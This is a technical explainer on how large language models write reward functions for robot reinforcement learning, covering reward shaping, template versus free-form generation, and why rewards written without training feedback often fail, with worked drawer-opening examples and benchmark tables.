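# Using large language models to write reward functions for robot skills, and the limits of writing them without feedback

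## Reward functions for robots and the human work behind them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot tries something, a formula or piece of code called the reward function gives a number for each state and action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's controller so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more frequent. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots, trained on huge amounts of text and code) to write them. How much labour this saves depends on what writing a reward function by hand involves.

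### One task: opening a drawer

For a robot arm in front of a cabinet in a physics simulator, the state is the situation at one instant, including where the arm is, how fast it is moving, and how far the drawer is open. The action is the command sent to the motors. In the drawer environment of *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the robot is a Franka arm with nine joints, so an action is nine numbers between −1 and 1. The policy is the learned controller, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded attempt.

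Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a rollout:

G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The algorithm maximises the discounted sum, which tends to surprise designers who think about one step at a time.

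The reward for a single step is typically a weighted sum of reward terms:

r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each term measures one thing the designer cares about, and its weight sets how much that thing counts. *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses four terms for opening a drawer: how close the gripper is to the handle, how well the gripper is aligned, a bonus of 0.5 when one finger is above the handle and the other below, and how far the drawer has moved. The last term is larger when the fingers are around the handle, presumably to keep the robot from prying the drawer open some other way. *HumanoidBench* (2024), a set of simulated tasks for human-shaped robots, uses only two terms at each step, 0.2 times a stability score plus 0.8 times how far the drawer has opened as a fraction of its full travel, and adds a one-time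 bonus on completion.

Somebody chose the numbers 0.2 and 0.8. The drawer task doesn't dictate them, and somebody else would have chosen other numbers or other terms. *Text2Reward* (2023) reprints an expert's reward for another version of the task, to compare it with model-written code, and that reward has at least seven terms. People still write rewards by hand. *FOCUS* (October 2026) lists a hand-written drawer reward in which a distance term doubles once the gripper comes within a threshold.

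### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, meaning the robot gets it only on success. It is hard to get badly wrong, but a robot that starts out moving at random may never open the drawer. Every attempt then scores 0, and the algorithm has no basis for ranking them. A dense reward also gives points for progress.

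ManiSkill's source code for *open_cabinet_drawer*, part of a public collection of simulated robot tasks, contains both a success test and a dense reward. A wheeled robot starts 1.6 to 1.8 metres from the cabinet and has 100 steps. It succeeds if the drawer is at least 75% open and nearly still. (The description at the top of the same file gives 90%, so even the success test has a loose end.) The dense reward adds a reaching term, 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to handle and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1, to an opening term that rises with the drawer. Working through the code gives these values:

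| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper 1 m from the handle, drawer closed | about 0.0001 |
| Gripper 20 cm away, drawer closed | 0.24 |
| Gripper 5 cm away, drawer closed | 0.76 |
| Drawer has barely moved | about 2 |
| Drawer halfway to the required opening | 3 |
| Drawer just short of the required opening | just under 4 |
| Drawer open far enough | 5 |

The 5 inside the tanh makes the reaching term almost flat at a metre, so it gives the robot very little guidance there. With a 1 instead, the term would be 0.24 at that distance. The reward also reaches its maximum as soon as the drawer is open far enough, even if it is still moving, although the success test requires it to be nearly still. This probably does little harm here, but it shows that a reward can differ from the success measure even in a dozen lines of competent code.

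Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), whose system *EUREKA* uses a language model to write rewards, define the reward function R separately from the success measure F. The designer wants the R for which a policy trained on R scores highest on F. The quality of a reward therefore depends only on the policy that training produces, and cannot be fully judged by reading the code.

### Reward hacking and potential-based shaping

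Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing the intended task. In the classic case, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a learner on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

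The drawer reward above could go wrong in a similar way if the simulator ended each attempt at the moment of success. A robot that held the drawer at 90% of the required opening would earn 3.8 per step, or 190 over 50 remaining steps before discounting. Finishing the job would earn 5 and end the attempt, so the best policy under that reward would be to stop just short. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give the general rule that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts.

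Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and there is a known form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner trains on the original reward plus F. (This F is a bonus and has nothing to do with the success measure above.) To see why it is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a rollout of T steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is

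γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same whatever the robot does. If γ is below 1, the final potential term shrinks toward zero as T grows, and if γ equals 1, the theorem requires the end state's potential to be zero. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. A Brown University course (2024) explains the undiscounted case by showing that the bonuses around any closed loop of states must add up to zero. With such a bonus, the bicycle would lose as much riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

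Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task. Most hand-written rewards are not potential-based. ManiSkill's drawer reward depends on where the drawer is at each step, whereas a potential-based bonus would depend on the change. Penalties on jerky or forceful commands depend on the action, which F does not include. The guarantee is also relative to the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, potential-based shaping does not correct it.

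Engineers don't simply switch to the safe form, mainly because the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, report that methods with the invariance guarantee often do worse in practice than plain training on the hand-written reward. The usual workaround is to add the task reward and the hand-written one, with a weight λ to balance them, and search for a λ that works, which takes many training runs. Their method trains two policies side by side, one on the hand-written reward alone and one on both rewards, and raises the weight of the task reward whenever the second policy falls behind the first on the task. This automates part of the tuning, but a person still has to write the reward terms.

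### How people arrive at a reward

People design reward functions mostly by trial and error: they write one, train the robot, watch what it does, and edit. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Seven had changed a reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole in it. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their rewards sub-optimal. The survey's question was about behaviour after training, however, and 4 of the 24 reported seeing nothing suboptimal. That would make the figure 83%, so the 89% may rest on a different count.

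The survey is small, and the experiment that Booth and colleagues ran alongside it is more informative. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world. The agent's task was to eat as often as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, but the reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Even so, 53% submitted rewards that did not correctly encode the task for all placements of food and water.

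The cause was usually the one-step thinking mentioned earlier. Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good each seemed and assigned numbers to match. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasonably, because this is better than being both. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the 0.3 accumulates with every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation. This is a toy task and the sample came from four US universities, but robotics is unlikely to be easier, since a reward for a drawer task has more terms and more ways for them to add up badly.

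Trial and error also fits a reward to the set-up used for tuning. In the same grid world, one reward function reached a mean cumulative score of 232,055 with the learning algorithm DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. A good reward may therefore fail because it was paired with the wrong algorithm, which makes it harder to learn from watching the results and editing the reward.

Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations. An expert steers the robot through the task many times, and an algorithm infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour looks optimal. This removes the need to write a formula, but good demonstrations take a lot of work to produce, and covering the situations a robot may meet requires many of them.

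People can instead compare. Shown two rollouts, a person says which is better, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such answers. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, point out that the rollouts need not be good ones, so the resulting policy can end up better than anything in the data. The standard link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of rollouts A and B, then

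P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

The coefficient β measures how reliable the judge is. At β = 0, the judge picks at random. If A's total exceeds B's by one point, the judge picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Fitting means searching for the reward parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. The model allows for some wrong answers, so a few of them do not ruin the fit. Only the difference between the totals enters the formula, so comparisons show which rollout is better but not how good either one is on its own. The drawback is again labour, since a person has to make the comparisons.

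### What a language model can take over

A language model can do several parts of this work. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes models that output reward values directly from models that write reward code. A model can also compare rollouts, which is the closest of these tasks to what human judges do.

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 score an agent's behavior directly. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a phrase), an account of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this met the objective. A small parser turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. In a negotiation game where the agent had to bargain in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive, agents trained this way matched the style 80% of the time, compared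 with 84% for agents trained on the true reward and 33% for agents whose reward came from a conventional classifier given the same three examples. None of the tasks involved a robot. A yes or no at the end of an attempt is also a sparse reward, which causes difficulty in tasks such as opening a drawer.

Asking the language model for a score at every step would make the reward dense, but it would require too many calls. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Benchmarking `FrankaCubeStack` and `FrankaCabinet` Questions*, gives 4,096 and 8,192 as the numbers of simulated copies trained in parallel on two Franka tasks. With 4,096 copies, a single 100-step attempt in each needs 409,600 reward values. Getting them one after another, at a hundredth of a second each, would take 68 minutes, and training takes many attempts. Parallel calls would shorten the wait, but the number of calls would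 stay the same. Even with far smaller games, Kwon and colleagues had to query GPT-3 in batches and store the answers for some experiments.

Reward code avoids this because the model writes the formula once and the simulator then evaluates it as ordinary arithmetic. Wang and colleagues, working mostly on grid-world puzzles, needed one to four model calls per reward function, compared with 3,000 training episodes for each puzzle. Comparing rollouts takes an intermediate number of calls, made after a round of training rather than during it. Systems that write a reward in one pass and systems that tune its numbers from rankings both rely on making few model calls.

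Papers on these systems often use the word "zero-shot", but with two different meanings. For Kwon and colleagues, a zero-shot prompt describes what the user wants and contains no worked examples. Zeng and colleagues apply the word to reward functions that the model writes without feedback from the environment and that nobody changes after training starts. Ma and colleagues' system writes its first reward without examples, which is zero-shot in Kwon's sense, but then revises it over several rounds, so the final reward is not zero-shot in Zeng's. A reward written from a prompt full of examples and never revised is zero-shot only in Zeng's sense. "One-pass" is a less ambiguous name for an unrevised reward. Whether a mistake like the 0.3 for standing at the water gets caught depends far more on whether anyone revises the reward than on whether the prompt contained examples.

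## How a language model writes a reward function in one pass

To write a reward for a robot, a language model needs a description of the task and of what the simulator can measure, such as the gripper's position or how far the drawer is open, because the code can't use anything else. A one-pass system therefore starts from a prompt that describes both the robot and the task. It also needs a program that turns the finished reward into movement. Two systems from 2023 were built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one, engineers write the reward terms beforehand and the model fills in targets and choices, while in the other the model writes the whole function.

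### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fix the form of the reward in advance:

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each r is a residual, a quantity that equals zero when the robot does exactly what the user wants. For the height of a four-legged robot, the residual is h − ψ, where h is the torso's current height and ψ is the target. The norm n, which squares the residual in the experiments, turns it into a penalty that is smallest at zero, and w is the weight. With a weight of 1, a target of 0.3 m and a torso at 0.2 m, this term contributes −0.01 to the reward, which can never exceed 0.

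The engineers wrote 11 kinds of residual for the four-legged robot and five for a robot arm with a human-like hand. The paper describes the model as setting both targets and weights. According to the appendix, however, the researchers chose default weights that give the terms about the same magnitude, and the model sets the targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. So GPT-4 does very little of the balancing between terms that takes up much of a human designer's time.

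An instruction such as "open the drawer" goes through two prompts. In the motion-description stage, GPT-4 rewrites the instruction by filling in a form. The form for the four-legged robot has blanks for the torso's height, tilt, heading and speed, plus optional lines for each foot. The prompt also includes facts the model could not guess, such as that the torso is about 0.3 m high when the robot stands on four feet and 0.65 m when it stands upright. The prompt has no examples of completed forms.

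In the reward-coding stage, a second prompt combines this description with a list of functions that set reward terms, one sample answer to show the format, and rules such as not inventing new functions. For the drawer, the lines of the answer that set the reward are:

```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

With the default weights, and taking q as the fraction by which the drawer is open, this amounts to

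R = −5·d² − 10·(q − 1)²

where d is the distance in metres from palm to handle. With the palm half a metre away and the drawer shut, the reward is −11.25. It rises to −10 when the palm reaches the handle, to −2.5 when the drawer is half open, and to 0 when it is fully open. The project page for *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* gives a similar example for the instruction to sit like a dog: the model set the torso at 0.15 m, half its standing height, pitched it up by 45 degrees and kept all four feet on the ground.

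A planner then uses the reward without any training. At each control step, it searches in simulation for a sequence of actions with a high total reward over a short horizon, sends the robot the first action, and plans again from the new state. Engineers call this model predictive control. The robot starts moving almost as soon as the code is ready, so a user can watch and ask for changes. But the planner needs a physics model of the robot and its surroundings for as long as it runs. Planning also explains part of the restriction on the reward's form: n must be smooth enough to differentiate twice, which suits planning methods that use slopes and curvature.

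Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the arm and hand, which have 27 joints between them. The tasks ranged from touching an object to standing on two legs, and included one instruction that mentioned only the early morning and the sun, where the robot had to face east. For each task GPT-4 wrote 10 reward programs, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks. A baseline in which GPT-4 wrote programs that call fixed skills solved 50%. (Neither figure is a whole number of tasks out of 17, so both must be approximate.)

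The gap depends partly on which skills the baseline had. For the arm and hand, it had only three: move the palm to a position, open the hand, and close the hand. These were enough for touching an object, but turning a faucet with them is hard, and a larger library would presumably have narrowed the gap. The paper's overall comparison also counts a task as solved if the best of N generated programs solves it. This measure is more generous than generating one program and using it, because finding the best program requires running them.

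When Yu and colleagues also removed the description stage and had GPT-4 go straight from the instruction to reward code, performance fell considerably. On the drawer task, the code often rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. Without the d² term in the formula above, the reward stays at −10 until the hand happens to move the drawer. A planner that looks only a short way ahead may never find such a movement. The printed answers for the faucet have the same omission.

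Describing a motion in words probably helps partly because it lets the model reason through the motion. But the form for the arm and hand also requires an opening sentence about which object the palm should move close to. The engineers had already decided that the hand must move toward an object, and the model only had to choose which one. Google Research's *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a plain-language account of the system, adds that users find the description easier to interpret than reward code.

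*SUN* (2026) still uses templates. Before training begins, a language model sets the weights of ready-made reward terms for each stage of a task. The model does balance the terms, but within narrow limits. The reward is divided by the sum of the weights, so weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as 2 and 4, and the prompt recommends ranges, such as 1.0 to 1.5 for less critical terms.

### Writing the whole function

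In *Text2Reward*, GPT-4 writes the reward as a Python function. The prompt includes a summary of the simulator written as Python classes, which group data with the functions that use it. The class for a Franka arm lists the gripper's position and orientation, the two fingers, the joint positions and speeds, how far the gripper is open on a scale from 0 to 1, and a function that checks whether the gripper is holding a given object. Each entry has a type and usually a short comment. This format takes less space than a flat list of every variable, and language models are trained on a great deal of Python.

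For objects with awkward shapes, the summary includes a function that returns a point cloud, a set of points on the object's surface. The reward code can then measure the distance from the gripper to the nearest part of a chair. The template system can't do this because it uses only one point per object.

The prompt also lists the typical components of a manipulation reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, a penalty on the robot's actions, and optional further constraints. It recommends using if-else statements to change the reward from stage to stage. In some experiments the prompt also includes the expert's reward code for the most similar other task. The paper calls prompts with such an example "few-shot" and prompts without one "zero-shot".

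The code may fail to run. The researchers checked 200 generated functions by hand, half written with an example and half without, and gave the model no chance to correct them. Without an example, 87% ran, and with one, 90% did. The most common error was using an attribute that belongs to a different class, and in a few cases the model invented an attribute. The full system runs each function before training and returns any error message to the model, which brings the error rate close to zero. This check catches code that crashes, but it doesn't show what the robot will do.

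A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. Training took about half an hour per task on Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks, and between half an hour and ten hours on ManiSkill2, an earlier version of the collection that contains the drawer task above. A bad reward wastes much more time here than with a planner, but the system does not need a physics model fast enough to plan with while the robot moves.

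On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as policies trained on the experts' rewards, or better. The researchers had chosen the settings of the learning algorithm to suit the experts' rewards and kept them fixed, which if anything favoured the experts. The paper counts four tasks on which generated rewards did better, and these presumably belong to the 13, since its abstract describes the 13 as similar or better. The tasks on which the rewards differed are more informative than the total:

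| Task | Result | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Cube | Code written with an example had a higher success rate than the expert's | Clear stages, different weights |
| Open Cabinet Door | Generated rewards learned faster than the expert's, and worked best without an example | Code written with an example left out the final stage, holding the door still |
| Turn Faucet | Code written without an example did better than code written with one | It let the robot push the handle with one side of the gripper |
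| Push Chair | Code written with an example solved the task, code without one did not | The task needs steps that the code only partly covered |
| Stack Cube | Neither kind solved the task reliably | None |
| Drawer Open (Meta-World) | Higher success rate than the expert's | None |
| Handle Press (Meta-World) | Faster learning than with the expert's | None |

GPT-4 most likely copied the numbers in its Pick Cube reward from the example in its prompt. The printed code gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same numbers as in the expert's reward for a different task, Lift Cube. GPT-4's code for Lift Cube, in turn, uses the 5 and 1 from the expert's reward for Pick Cube. The Lift Cube numbers happened to work better on Pick Cube than the expert's own numbers for that task. This result is useful, but it isn't evidence of tuning, although the paper takes it as a sign that language models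 can tune a reward's numbers as well as its structure.

Zeng and colleagues later trained policies on *Text2Reward*'s zero-shot rewards for four ManiSkill2 tasks, which the model wrote without an example. With the rewards left unchanged, success on Pick Cube and Push Chair was close to zero, so the good results on those two tasks depended on having expert code to imitate.

*Text2Reward* also covers six movements by two simulated walking robots, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", for which no expert rewards existed. All six rewards came from prompts without examples, and success ranged from 94% for the ant walking forward to 100% for the hopper moving forward and doing a back flip. The researchers themselves judged success by watching 100 rollouts of each movement. The test was probably not very strict about how the code achieved its result, since the back-flip reward increases with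 the absolute speed of rotation at the foot, which is the same for a front flip.

The choice of model mattered a lot in 2023. On most of the Meta-World tasks, GPT-4's rewards did clearly better than those from Llama 2 and Code Llama, two models from Meta that anyone could download, although Llama 2 came close on the button-pressing task.

### What each design gives up

A template prevents the model from referring to a quantity that doesn't exist, giving a penalty the wrong sign or producing a term a thousand times larger than the others, because engineers have already chosen the quantities, signs and scales. But they have to repeat this work for each type of robot body, and the model can only use what they have provided. Yu and colleagues list the lack of rewards that change over time as a limitation, and describe having models write rewards from scratch as an important next step.

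It is hard to measure how much worse a reward is when it must be a fixed sum of terms. *Text2Reward* reports one attempt, which took the experts' rewards for six ManiSkill2 tasks, removed every if-else statement, and added up the remaining terms. On lifting a cube, picking up a cube and turning a faucet, policies trained on these sums did about as well as policies trained on zero-shot code, but they failed on the three harder tasks. The paper concludes that harder tasks need staged rewards. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, but an expert who had to write a plain sum would have chosen different terms and weights. Yu and colleagues also designed their form for a planner, and their system opened a drawer with two terms and no stages.

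Free-form code needs no hand-built reward terms, but people still have to write the summary of the simulator. The code can also contain errors that no interpreter will report. *Text2Reward*'s zero-shot function for the cabinet drawer adds 1.0 at every step in which the handle is still, including every step before the robot touches it. The term for opening the drawer is worth much less, so this looks like a serious mistake. The printed zero-shot function for the cabinet door contains the same line, but on that task zero-shot rewards trained policies faster than the expert's did. If the printed function is typical, the apparent mistake did little harm on the door task.

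### A generated reward for opening a drawer

Zeng and colleagues print a complete function that GPT-4 wrote for their system, which later tunes the function's numbers. The prompt leaves out the simulator's source code and gives a fixed list of 11 observations, including the gripper's pose, the distance from gripper to object, the distance from object to goal, and whether the robot is in contact with the object. The task description is "open cabinet drawer as much as possible". Before writing any code, GPT-4 must break the task into steps, list what the robot should do and avoid at each step, and match every item to an observation. The function must then reward the things to do, penalize the things to avoid, and take every adjustable number as an argument with a default value.

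The function it wrote adds up seven terms:

| Term | What the code computes | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Minus the distance from gripper to handle | 1.0 |
| Approach | Minus the distance from gripper to handle | 1.0 |
| Grasp | 1 if the gripper is in contact with the drawer | 1.0 |
| Pull | Minus the drawer's remaining distance to its goal | 1.0 |
| Collision penalty | −1 if there is a collision | 1.0 |
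| Non-progress penalty | −1 if there is no contact and the gripper is more than 2 cm from the handle | 1.0 |
| Excessive distance penalty | Minus the distance from gripper to handle, if it is more than 15 cm | 0.1 |

The code is quite a good outline of the task. It has separate terms for going to the handle, making contact, pulling and avoiding collisions, and each term has the right sign. An engineer would recognise it as a reasonable first draft.

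The details are weaker. The alignment and approach terms are the same quantity, so the distance to the handle has a total weight of 2, and changing either weight has the same effect. The function doesn't measure alignment in the usual sense of the gripper's angle relative to the handle, although the prompt provided the gripper's pose. The "grasp" term rewards contact, although the prompt also described a way to check for a grasp. According to a comment in the code, the non-progress penalty applies when the gripper is not getting closer, but the code never compares one step with the next, so a gripper moving steadily towards the handle receives the full penalty until it is within 2 cm.

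The default weights look like placeholders. Six of the seven are 1.0, although the terms have very different ranges. Contact is either 0 or 1, while the pull term can change only by the length of the drawer's travel. Suppose that travel is 30 cm and the code measures distances in metres. With the gripper a metre away and the drawer shut, the reward is −3.4 per step. With the gripper on the handle it is about 0.7, and with the drawer fully open it is 1.0. Reaching the handle raises the reward by about 4.1, while opening the drawer adds only 0.3. Imbalances like this often make one-pass rewards fail in training.

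GPT-4 also wrote the 2 cm and 15 cm thresholds into the body of the function, despite the instruction to put such numbers among the arguments. Zeng and colleagues' system adjusts only the arguments, so later tuning cannot change either threshold.

### Choosing the right quantities

The drawer code's main strength is its choice of what to measure. Zeng and Xu (2023) reach the same conclusion about GPT-style models in general in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, an earlier version of the same project. For the task of touching an object, the model kept the robot's joint positions and the object's position and discarded the joint velocities, which hardly matter for a simple touch. Zeng and Xu found that the structure of the functions was generally sound, but the numbers were not calibrated to a realistic robot.

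The choice is easier because people have usually done part of it in advance. Zeng and colleagues' list already contains the distance to the object and the distance to the goal as ready-made quantities. *Text2Reward*'s prompt names both as typical ingredients of a reward, and Yu and colleagues' form includes the line about the palm. When Yu and colleagues removed the form, GPT-4 often left out the hand's approach to the handle, one of the most basic quantities in the drawer task. The 2023 results therefore support only the modest claim that GPT-4 usually picked the right measurements when given a short list of sensible ones and some hints.

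More recent models have been given less help. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, gave GPT-5 only a task description and definitions of the states and actions, kept the best of five functions, and froze it. They then trained a neural network on comparisons between rollouts to add a correction to the frozen reward. On four Meta-World tasks with direct access to object positions, policies trained this way learned faster when the frozen reward came from GPT-5 than when it was a simple hand-written one. On a four-legged walking task, they learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with a hand-written reward for keeping the torso upright, and Cao and colleagues conclude that language models struggle with the dynamics of walking. Every policy was also trained with the learned correction, so these results do not show how well GPT-5's rewards would work alone.

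A quantity can also be relevant to a task but still be bad to reward. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases with simulated hands. In one, the task was to lift a pot, and the language model added a term for its upward speed. This signal fluctuated so much during contact that training collapsed. In the other, the model rewarded the robot for having the scissors open, and the robot learned to hold them slightly open and collect the reward without finishing the task. Both terms sound sensible enough that a person reading the code might well have approved them.

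Yang and colleagues give the language model evidence about which reward terms have helped in the past. They train policies on several tasks under many different weightings of the candidate terms, record how well each policy does, and build a map of which quantities influence success. The language model uses this map to discard misleading terms when it writes a reward for a new task. They report that these rewards match those of systems that revise their code over many rounds. The model writes each new reward in one pass, but building the map requires many earlier training runs, and the map applies only to tasks with similar physics.

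## Why a reward written without feedback often fails

Since a reward is only as good as the policy trained on it, the quality of a reward R depends on the learning algorithm A, the robot or simulator M and the success measure F:

F(A(M, R))

A one-pass system must choose R without knowing A(M, R). Even if its prompt includes the simulator's source code, predicting from that code what a policy would learn amounts to running the training. Control engineers call such a process open-loop because it receives no measurement of its result. A heater on a timer is also open-loop, and it works well enough if the person who set the timer knew how quickly the room warms.

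A reward written in one pass can still work, but nothing in training can correct one that fails, and the chance of success depends on how exact its numbers have to be. With unrevised rewards, Zeng and colleagues got almost no success on picking up a cube but 97% on opening a cabinet door.

### Numbers that depend on the robot

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from the template system of Yu and colleagues. When instructed to make a four-legged robot moonwalk, the model set the target height of the robot's torso at 0.3 m. When asked why, it replied that the value was arbitrary and should be adjusted to the robot's design.

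The example is weaker than it looks because the engineers' prompt had already given 0.3 m as the robot's height on four feet, and the model most likely copied it. In Yu and colleagues' own demonstration, the robot moonwalks on its hind legs with its torso about twice as high. A model's explanation for a number is also poor evidence of how it chose that number. Still, the prompt could include a sensible height only because someone can measure a torso before training starts, whereas the right weight for a reward term depends on what the policy learns.

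Wang and colleagues measured how much a single weight can matter in DoorKey-5×5, a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To the reward for success, they added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, using a standard method called Random Network Distillation. The agent succeeded 100% of the time with a weight of 0.01 on the bonus, 15% with 0.1 and less than 5% with 0.5. Training without the bonus solves this task, so the larger weights caused the failures. On the larger DoorKey-8×8 grid, the agent succeeded no more than 1% of the time with any of the three weights. No language model wrote this bonus, but one that had to pick its weight from a description of the task would have had little information to guide the choice.

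### One drawer reward, two weights

An invented example shows how the right weight can depend on the robot. Suppose a language model writes this reward for each step of opening a drawer:

r = contact − w · (distance still to open) − (distance to handle)

Contact is 1 when the gripper touches the handle and 0 otherwise, and distances are in metres. The drawer has 30 cm to travel, and an attempt lasts 100 steps. One policy grips the handle and stays there without pulling. Another pulls, but the gripper sometimes slips off and has to return, so its contact averages 0.7 over the attempt.

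| Policy | Contact | Still to open | To handle | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the handle | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Pull the drawer | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 57 | 37 |

(The averages are per step, and the totals ignore discounting.) At w = 1, the better policy under this reward is to hold the handle and never open the drawer. At w = 3, it is to pull. The two are equal when

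1 − 0.30w = 0.67 − 0.10w

which gives w = 1.65. Nothing in the code marks 1 as the wrong side of the line, and a person reviewing it would probably let it through.

The crossing point is the amount pulling loses in contact and distance to the handle (0.33) divided by the amount it gains in drawer travel (0.20). Both numbers depend on the robot. With rubber fingertips that slip less, pulling might average 0.9 for contact and 0.01 for distance to the handle. The crossing point would then fall to 0.55, and the same code with w = 1 would work.

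Whether pulling earns more than holding the handle also depends on how far training has got. Early on, a clumsy pull might average 0.4 for contact, 0.25 for the distance still to open and 0.05 for the distance to the handle. Holding the handle earns more than that for any w below 13, so the algorithm may settle on holding before it reaches skilled pulling, which earns more. Setting w very high guards against this, but the term is a constant −0.3w until the robot moves the drawer, and a large constant can make the small differences in the distance to the handle harder to learn from.

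Zeng and colleagues describe a real case of this on the cabinet tasks. When the reward for reaching was high and the reward for pulling was low, the policy learned to stay in contact with the handle, because poor pulling lost contact and lowered the reward. They noticed this by examining the trained policy's behavior, a step that a one-pass system doesn't include.

### A test on thirteen tasks

Wang and colleagues compared one-pass rewards with revised ones in 13 environments. Nine are grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square with seven possible actions and usually gets a reward only for finishing. The other four have continuous physics: two simulated arms that reach for a target, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged hopper. The results are limited evidence about robots like the one at the drawer, because nothing slips in a grid world and neither arm has to grasp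 or pull anything.

In the one-pass condition, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a Python function that the training program used unchanged. In the refined condition, the program first trained a policy on the function in a short test run (500 episodes in the grid worlds), then sent the model the code, the success rate, the average reward and any warnings these numbers triggered. The model could revise the function up to three times, stopping early if success reached 95%, and then training started again from scratch. Most conditions had ten runs, each with its own generated function.

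The table gives success over the last 100 training episodes as a percentage, except in the last two rows, which give the total reward per episode. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Environment | No added reward | One-pass | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 |
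| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 1.0 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 0.3 ± 0.7 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 ± 5.0 | 6.6 ± 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 ± 4.1 | 73.7 ± 6.5 | 75.4 |
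| FetchReach (seven-joint arm) | 6.5 | 7.5 ± 2.6 | 12.8 ± 8.0 | 8.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1864 | 2190 ± 405 | 2215 ± 485 | 2287 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 ± 101 | 472 ± 112 | 462 |

On DoorKey-8×8, one-pass rewards averaged 58.3% success with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. That is close to the largest spread possible around such a mean, so most of the ten functions must have either nearly solved the task or almost completely failed. The average is therefore a misleading description of a typical one-pass reward here, which has roughly even odds of being good or useless.

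On LavaGap, FourRooms and even the easy DoorKey-5×5, agents did worse on average with one-pass rewards than with no added reward. On Reacher, one-pass rewards helped, and revising them didn't improve results further. Every method failed on two grid worlds.

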